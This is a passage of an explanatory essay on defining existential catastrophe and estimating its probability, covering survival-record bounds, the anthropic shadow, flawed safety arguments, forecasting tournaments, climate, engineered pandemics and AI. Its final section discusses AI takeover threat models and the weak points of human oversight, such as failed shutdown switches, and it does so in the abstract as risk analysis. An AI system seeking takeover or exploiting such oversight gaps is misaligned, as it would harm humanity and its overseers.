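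Objective chances would avoid this difficulty. If the regime's technology makes escape almost impossible, the chance of escape drops at the takeover whatever anyone knows, and the discovery does not lower it further. A catastrophe would then be a large fall in expected value between two dates, calculated from the chances at each. Greaves looks to the chances that people use in describing the everyday world, such as the one-half chance that a fair coin lands heads. President Kennedy used a chance of this kind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chances of fundamental physics would not work, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at all times and expected value never falls.

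Psychology, biology and political science might each give different objective chances, and it is unclear which of them should define a catastrophe. This is why Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, though these also have an awkward consequence. If a permanent tyranny had begun in 2010 and everyone had known it ever since, the evidence in 2023 would already include it, so supposing that it happened would not change the probabilities, and the takeover would not count as a catastrophe. One can reply that it was a catastrophe relative to the evidence just before it happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who proposed the definition by expected value in 2015, had objective probabilities in mind.

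### What is "potential"?

Bostrom and Ord describe existential catastrophe as a loss of potential, and Greaves asks what the idea of potential adds. Potential might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. She tests this reading with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, because the best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, but it has lost nearly all realistic hope. Strictly speaking, even extinction might leave the best future possible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity.

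Potential might instead mean how well things would be expected to go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading too. People worry about permanent tyranny largely because they do not expect humanity to act well, but this reading assumes that it does. She concludes that the best remaining interpretation of potential is expected value.

If people do overthrow the dictatorship, despite having only a 1% chance, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count the takeover as an existential catastrophe and the escape as its opposite, an *existential eucatastrophe*, which is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe,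 and the chance of a future one is an "existential hope". Losing the chance of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, because it would destroy most of the remaining value.

Whether an event is a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe depends on what was likely beforehand. Greaves makes this point with an abstract model, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a free future is worth 1,000, a permanent tyranny 100 and immediate extinction 0. If freedom and tyranny are equally likely, the expected value is 550, and either outcome changes it by 450, or 82%. With α at 50%, tyranny is then an existential catastrophe and freedom is a eucatastrophe. If freedom has only a 1% chance and tyranny 99%, the expected value is 109. Freedom would add 891, about eight times the existing total, but tyranny would remove only 9. The formula therefore doesn't count a tyranny that everyone already expects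 as an existential catastrophe, which is strange if the term is meant to pick out the worst outcomes.

### Can an existential catastrophe happen gradually?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that debates about AI focus too much on sudden disasters. Under her *decisive* hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

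Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into weapons against infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments, busy with their own crises, fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

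Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. That connectedness explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why nobody would ever rebuild. Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that a plausible account of permanent collapse needs a reason why recovery would not occur. Without one, the 2040 scenario is a global catastrophe, not an existential one, and Kasirzadeh does allow a weaker version of her hypothesis that claims only a global catastrophe.

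*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any triggering event. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work. If AI does most of the work, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that profit from replacing people have more power to shape the law. People could lose influence gradually until they could not regain it.

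Gradual losses fit the wording of Bostrom's and Ord's definitions well enough, since potential can be destroyed slowly. Bostrom's 2002 classification included "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation loses what people value "gradually but irrevocably". Ord calls an existential catastrophe "a single decisive event" in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes. But according to Convergence Analysis, he dates slow catastrophes such as climate change to the point of no return, which could pass long before the worst harm and without anyone noticing.

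The definition by expected value has more trouble with gradual losses. Suppose that humanity's loss of influence lowers the expected value of its future by 2% a year. Half of that value is gone after 35 years, but no single year's loss is close to 50%. The analyst could treat all 35 years as one event, or compare the chances in the first year with those in the last, as in Greaves's version with objective chances. Either way, the analyst has to decide where the event begins and ends, just as they had to decide whether the 155 road deaths were one outcome or many.

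Kasirzadeh's trigger, the cyberattack, may resemble the supervolcano. If society in 2040 is so fragile that some other shock would soon have destroyed it anyway, the cyberattack removes little expected value, because humanity had already lost its future.

### Value-laden and descriptive definitions

Whether disempowerment is an existential catastrophe also depends on what is valuable. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over civilisation's course. They treat it as a separate endpoint from extinction and irreversible collapse, and note that people might remain alive and prosperous. Someone who cares only about welfare could think that nothing had been lost in such a future, while someone who cares about self-government could think that nearly everything had. Kulveit and colleagues call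 even the prosperous version an enormous loss of human potential. People with these different values could agree about every fact and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

Bostrom acknowledges that two of his four classes of existential catastrophe, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, require value judgements. He considers the other two, extinction and permanent stagnation, purely descriptive. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent another that would have been worse.

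Definitions that mention only extinction or the number of deaths avoid much of this disagreement. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both saw possible advantages in a descriptive definition, including that some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language. Experts who estimate the probability of extinction are also at least estimating the same thing. This helps to explain why a legislature might define existential risk as the American Act does.

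But a purely descriptive definition can leave out outcomes that are just as bad. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out permanent tyranny and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A population threshold, such as the death of nine-tenths of humanity, would leave out a bloodless but permanent takeover, and it would also include a war from which the survivors fully recovered.

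Descriptive conditions also involve value judgements, because someone has to choose the conditions. Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. This excludes her example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the loss of humanity's whole future. Greaves thinks excluding the case is reasonable because nobody expects anything like it, and the condition keeps attention on realistic dangers. Torres objects that "permanent" also excludes a civilisation that lies in ruins for billions of years and then recovers.

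Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever the speaker means extinction. That makes a claim clearer but narrower. If the chance of extinction this century were 1% and the chance of permanent tyranny were 10%, a government that asked only about extinction would miss most of the danger.

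## How can anyone estimate the probability of something that has never happened?

Humanity has never gone extinct, so researchers estimate the probability by looking at how long humans have survived, how often safety arguments turn out to be wrong, what steps a disaster would have to go through, and what good forecasters believe.

### The survival record

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very surprising if natural disasters wiped out species like ours every few thousand years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this fact to limit the danger from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ. If T is the total lifespan of the species, the probability of surviving at least t years is

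P(T ≥ t) = e^(−μt).

If μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million. To get a bound, they choose a small value for this probability and solve for μ. Survival has a one in a million chance when μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 ≈ 13.8 / 200,000, which is about 1 in 14,000 a year. It has a one in ten chance when μ ≈ 2.3 / 200,000, or 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer track record gives tighter bounds:

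| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly rate that gives survival a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate that gives survival a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| An older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, 1 in 14,000 a year comes to about 0.7%, and 1 in 870,000 a year to about 0.01%.

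These calculations show how unlikely our survival would have been if the extinction rate were high. They do not give the probability that the rate is high, which also depends on other evidence, but here that evidence also suggests a low rate. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, and asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once in 6 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than once in 87,000 years, but our ancestors survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years.

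The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk since early humans faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and putting t = 80 into the same formula, with the one in ten test, rules out only extinction rates above about 1 in 35 a year. Some natural dangers have also changed. Air travel, for example, can now spread a disease that would once have died out locally. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous.

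"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" argues that human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but admits that the evidence for this is much more speculative. Its example uses Kennedy's estimate of a one in three chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the chance of extinction that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the paper's most cautious bound on natural risk. The "one in a thousand" is only a supposition. Humanity's survival record is also evidence only about extinction, so it puts no limit on the chance of a permanent tyranny.

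### The anthropic shadow

Everyone who studies the record of past disasters belongs to a species that survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes risk estimates based on the record too low, because observers never find a disaster in their past that would have prevented them from existing. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have observed.

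In their main example, a supervolcano has a one in two chance of erupting in each period, and life has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. In any period, the chance of an eruption that life survives is ½ × 1/10 = 0.05, and the chance that life survives the period is ½ + 0.05 = 0.55. Observers who are still alive after many periods should therefore expect to find eruptions in 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven, of those periods. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency they find.

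Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that the observers should multiply their estimate by 5.5. The calculation predicts the record from a known eruption rate, whereas the observers have to infer the rate from the record, with their own survival as part of the evidence.

Suppose they look back on eleven periods with one eruption, and the true chance of an eruption is either 1/2 or 1/11. The probabilities of what they observed are as follows.

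| Observation | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The single eruption favours the higher rate, as the argument for the anthropic shadow implies, but survival favours the lower rate much more strongly. Someone comparing a 1/11 chance of heads with a 1/2 chance would get the same final ratio, 72 to 1, from a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. So the observers can treat the record like any other series of trials, and if it is long enough, they should be confident that the true rate is close to the observed one.

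A fishing analogy makes the anthropic shadow seem more important than it is. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Thomas replies that this inference depends on why the net has holes that size. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Likewise, observers could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, but that they exist so late is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

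Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would still exist if all earthlings had died. Unlike them, she could have discovered that a fatal eruption had happened. Yet both know the same history, and it is hard to see why an earthling should draw a different conclusion from it. The most disputable part of the argument concerns the number of observers. Worlds with fewer fatal eruptions contain more people over time, and on some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, this affects the probabilities. Thomas answers that people should match their confidence to the known chances, as they do with coins, without first working out how a toss might change the future population.

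Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bounds for this kind of bias in 2019, assuming that a species needs time to become capable of studying its past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the bias raises their bound of 1 in 14,000 only to about 1 in 12,000. The bias is small because, in a world with a high extinction rate, the few species that became scientific would have done so quickly and would see a short past. The record becomes uninformative only if science takes a nearly fixed 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. Thomas argues that the bounds would hold even then, since surviving the 200,000 years would still be evidence of a low rate. Despite this theoretical disagreement, the two analyses reach nearly the same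 numbers.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A new machine has no survival record, so people must rely on arguments about how it works. Some physicists worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator in New York State, might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Others replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. An influential analysis using this kind of argument put the chance of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation.

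Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster, A the soundness of the argument and ¬A the presence of a serious flaw. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A).

Suppose a report gives a probability of one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if it were. Then

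P(X) ≈ 1/1,000,000,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

The result is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would barely change a reported probability of 10%.

Ord and colleagues divide possible mistakes into failures of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Calculation errors are common even where lives depend on the result. Hospital studies suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. The RHIC analysis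 had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the two in a billion probability the analysis was supposed to establish.

Five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that the cosmic ray argument ignored observer selection. They corrected for it and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues count this omission as a demonstrated flaw in the original safety case. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the correction was the mistake, but in either case capable specialists got an important safety argument wrong.

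A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva reduced the problem by using three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, any microscopic black holes would quickly evaporate. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them harmless. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes, which would have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments were fully independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million. Arguments about the same machine share some physics, so the actual gain is smaller.

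The study gave no numerical probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind the study spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Under the formula above, a number that small adds almost nothing, so the overall probability depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but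 that rules out only fairly high probabilities of one.

The method's weak point is the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|¬A). In the example above, raising it from one in a thousand to one in ten would raise the overall probability to about one in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a billion would make the flaw irrelevant. Many flawed arguments have true conclusions, and a high rate of mistakes in scientific papers gives little indication of how dangerous a collider would be if its safety report contained a mistake.

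Ord and colleagues answer two other objections. One is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. This is true for middling probabilities, but when an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The other is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply depends heavily on how one judges what is plausible.

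### Breaking a disaster into steps

Another approach is to estimate the separate things that would have to go wrong. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. The probability that a particular threat causes extinction is

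p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and e the probability that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 1%, p is 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

Halving any of the three numbers halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which one they can halve the most times with a given budget. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100%, because a catastrophic impact would affect the whole world at once. Money therefore does more good when spent on deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, or on securing food supplies, which lowers e. When each layer can stop a threat and the budget is large, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out.

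The formula is exact, but it is easy to put the wrong numbers into it. Each probability must be for a threat that has already got through the earlier layers, and threats that get through one layer are often the kind that get through the next. Imagine 100 outbreaks that have passed the first layer. Ninety-nine are ordinary, with a 1% chance of getting through each of the remaining two layers. One comes from a virus designed to defeat both, and has a 90% chance at each. The average chance of getting through a layer is about 1.9%, and multiplying this by itself gives about 0.04%. The true average chance of getting through both is about 0.8%, more than 20 times as high, because nearly all the danger comes from the designed virus.

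One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had diverted extra flights to the airport, and the crowding forced planes to taxi along the runway. An estimate that treats each threat separately will miss such combinations.

Decomposition is most useful when data exist for some of the steps. For instance, engineers may know how often a warning system gives false alarms. But nobody has observed what share of global catastrophes end in extinction, so e has to come largely from judgement.

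### Asking forecasters

The largest attempt to collect such judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about events no more than two years ahead.

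Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward people once the outcome is known, which doesn't help with a question about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Their tournament paid bonuses for these predictions and for persuasive explanations. This gives people a reason to take long-range questions seriously, but forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong.

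The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Both groups' extinction estimates are well above the bounds from the survival record. Even a natural rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would give only about 0.6% by 2100, so both groups must think that most of the danger comes from human activity. They disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as evidence about each threat.

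Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of debate, despite payments for good arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

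The experts' median may also be higher than that of their professions as a whole. Commenters on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views. Even a much weaker effect could exceed the sixfold gap between the two medians.

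By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

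Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions are a poor test of whether someone can foresee a catastrophe, since a rule that always predicts "no extinction" is right every year until extinction happens. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

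So far, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk are all close to zero. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. A connection may emerge when more of the questions resolve in 2030, but relying on it would still require assuming that people who forecast well over eight years also forecast well over nearly eighty.

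## How do climate change, engineered pandemics and AI differ as objects of assessment?

Researchers know very different things about climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The three risks differ in what evidence supports the probability estimates, how bad the worst outcome could be, how the harm would become global, and what would change the estimates.

### Climate change

Climate scientists can give a probability distribution for the first step, from greenhouse gases to warming. The key quantity is *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gives a best estimate of 3 °C. Its "likely" range, which has a probability of at least 66%, is 2.5 to 4 °C.

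High values of climate sensitivity matter most for catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an 18% chance that the sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. That looks high beside the IPCC's "very likely" range, which the blogger justdean gives as 2 to 5 °C in *Climate Sensitivity*. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, which leaves at most 10% above 5 °C, so at least 8 of the 18 percentage points would have to fall between 4.5 and 5 °C.

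Research since the IPCC's assessment has not settled the value of climate sensitivity. James Hansen and colleagues estimated it in 2023 at 4.8 °C, give or take 1.2 °C, mainly from evidence about the end of ice ages. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combined climate models with the temperature record and got an estimate centred on 3.00 °C. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues instead estimated the short-term response, before the oceans have caught up. Even with the record heat of 2023 and 2024 included, they got about 1.8 °C, the same as the IPCC.

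The amount of warming also depends on how much people emit. Many studies of extreme warming used a coal-heavy future that led to 4.5 °C by 2100. In April 2026, climate modellers published seven new scenarios that leave this future out. According to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*, the modellers now consider the old high-emission pathways "implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. But the best case has become worse. *The Worst Climate Future Is Less Likely* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that even the lowest new scenario passes the Paris Agreement's goal of 1.5 °C.

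High climate sensitivity remains a danger even if an emissions scenario is dropped. If carbon dioxide settled at twice its pre-industrial level, the Earth would eventually warm by 3 °C on the best estimate and by 5 °C at the top of the very likely range.

There is no comparable distribution for the second step, from warming to social collapse. Kemp and colleagues calculate that with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C by around 2070, compared with about 30 million now. Nobody can yet calculate how many of the 2 billion would die, move or go to war. Kemp and colleagues suggest that warming could trigger wars, spread disease or leave the world unable to recover from another disaster, and that failures of food supply, finance and government could reinforce each other across borders. They call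 for more research on these possibilities and note that few studies quantify the global damage from warming of 3 °C or more.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such scenarios, but think the scenarios already get too much weight in scientific and public debate. The new scenarios support their position on emissions, but don't show what a given amount of warming would do to societies, which is the question Kemp and colleagues ask.

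Baum (2024) points out in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Ord finds it hard to see how heat stress could cause an existential catastrophe, even with an extreme 20 °C of warming, since people could still live on some coasts and high ground. Baum replies that people might fail to survive even if survival was possible, for example because the habitable places had poor soil or too little rain. Ord is asking whether humanity could cope, whereas Baum is asking how likely it is to fail. Baum also objects that Ord's definition excludes any event that leaves even a tiny chance of fulfilling humanity's potential, though Ord does allow for a remote chance of recovery.

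Baum's main argument is that uncertainty strengthens the case for treating climate change as a global catastrophic risk. Suppose two threats have an expected severity of 4 on a scale where 10 marks a global catastrophe, and that severity follows a bell curve. The chance of passing 10 is about 0.1% for a threat with a standard deviation of 2 and about 7% for one with a standard deviation of 4. The argument works only when the expected severity is below the threshold, since above it more uncertainty would make catastrophe less likely. It also applies to every poorly understood threat, so it can justify including climate change among global catastrophic risks but can't show how high it ranks, and Baum leaves the size of the risk open.

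He also compares climate change with nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Extreme versions of both would cause catastrophe through simple mechanisms, by overheating people or freezing crops. Moderate versions could become global catastrophes only through long chains of famine, conflict and disease. Climate models give moderate warming a higher probability than extreme warming, but its social effects are harder to predict. A good account of how societies break down would therefore change the estimated probability of catastrophe more than better estimates of climate sensitivity would.

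### Engineered pandemics

Natural outbreaks have a long record, and forecasters who can use it tend to agree. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, compares the forecasts of superforecasters and experts on biological risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster put the probability of a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen at 1%, and the median expert put it at 0.85%. The two groups disagreed less on this than on any other biological question.

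Engineered pandemics have no historical record, and the record of natural pandemics is a poor guide to them because an attacker can choose a method that defeats existing defences. Once a contagious disease is loose, its route to global harm is easy to explain, because infected people carry it across borders.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey on whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, would make biological attacks more likely. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

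| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a key laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models and DNA suppliers must screen orders and customers | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Someone whose estimate is 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI passes the test, should raise it to 1.5% on learning that AI has passed.

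A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make this move. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and specialists a similar question, but counted accidents as well as attacks and added outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The median forecast was still 0.3%. The two surveys polled different people, so their results do not strictly conflict, but the later group may have doubted that success on a test carries over to the laboratory.

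A randomised trial found less benefit from AI than the forecasters had expected. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and others with AI models as well. About 5% of those with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecasts had been 27% with AI and 12% without. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates of the probability of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for newer ones. If a repeat found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would rise to 0.7%.

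So evidence can move these estimates, but they differ widely. Before the trial's results came out, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, combines past cases with expert judgement. It estimates that if AI gave many more people the necessary skills, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. This works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and $8 million per death, which is close to the value of a statistical life in the water filter example. The probabilities are similar to those in the expert survey, but this is weak confirmation because both rely on expert opinion.

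None of these figures is the probability of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths is 100 times the toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a tenth of humanity is 8,000 times that toll. Estimating the chance of these larger events would require knowing how often a deliberately started epidemic grows that large, and there is no record of that either.

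### Advanced AI

For AI, even the record of smaller disasters is missing. There is no reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such things end badly. Philosophers have therefore tried to break the question into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of the premises is false. They describe four ways in which this could happen, and a difficulty for each:

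- *Technical plateau.* Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough. But AI could speed up its own improvement, and millions of systems at a human level might be dangerous even if none was superintelligent.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans research that would make AI more capable. But the whole world would have to keep the ban, and each country could gain by breaking it.
- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity. But AI systems and people may compete for resources, and people's efforts to control the systems could create further conflict.
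- *Oversight.* People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But every safeguard has a weak point, such as a human supervisor who misses something or a shutdown switch that fails.

Let s₁ be the probability of the first survival story, s₂ the probability of the second if the first fails, and so on. Then

P(humanity is destroyed) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

| Chance of each story, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that humanity is destroyed |
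|---|---|
| 90% for each | 0.01% |
| 50% for each | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above | 21.6% |
| 10% for each | 65.6% |

The optimist in the first row and the pessimist in the last differ by a factor of 9 on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on the result. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5% or so, because a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. To get down to 5%, someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of one plateau or the other must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75%.

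Figures in the middle of the table are less informative than they look. A person with no idea might answer 50% to every question. Multiplying those answers gives 25% for two questions, 6.25% for four and about 0.4% for eight, so their result depends on how finely someone has divided the problem.

The time frame also matters. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and a yearly risk of disaster of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years. This is why they are pessimistic about oversight. But if better safety methods halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would never exceed about 0.2%. They reply that safety methods will sometimes fall behind new capabilities, and that a few such lapses could be enough to cause disaster over such a long period.

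Leonard Dung objects that the method tends to overestimate the danger because it can miss ways of surviving. For example, many powerful AI systems might have bad goals but stop one another from taking over. He suggests treating the method's result as an upper bound. The more usual method, which adds up the ways AI could destroy humanity, can miss some of them and so gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

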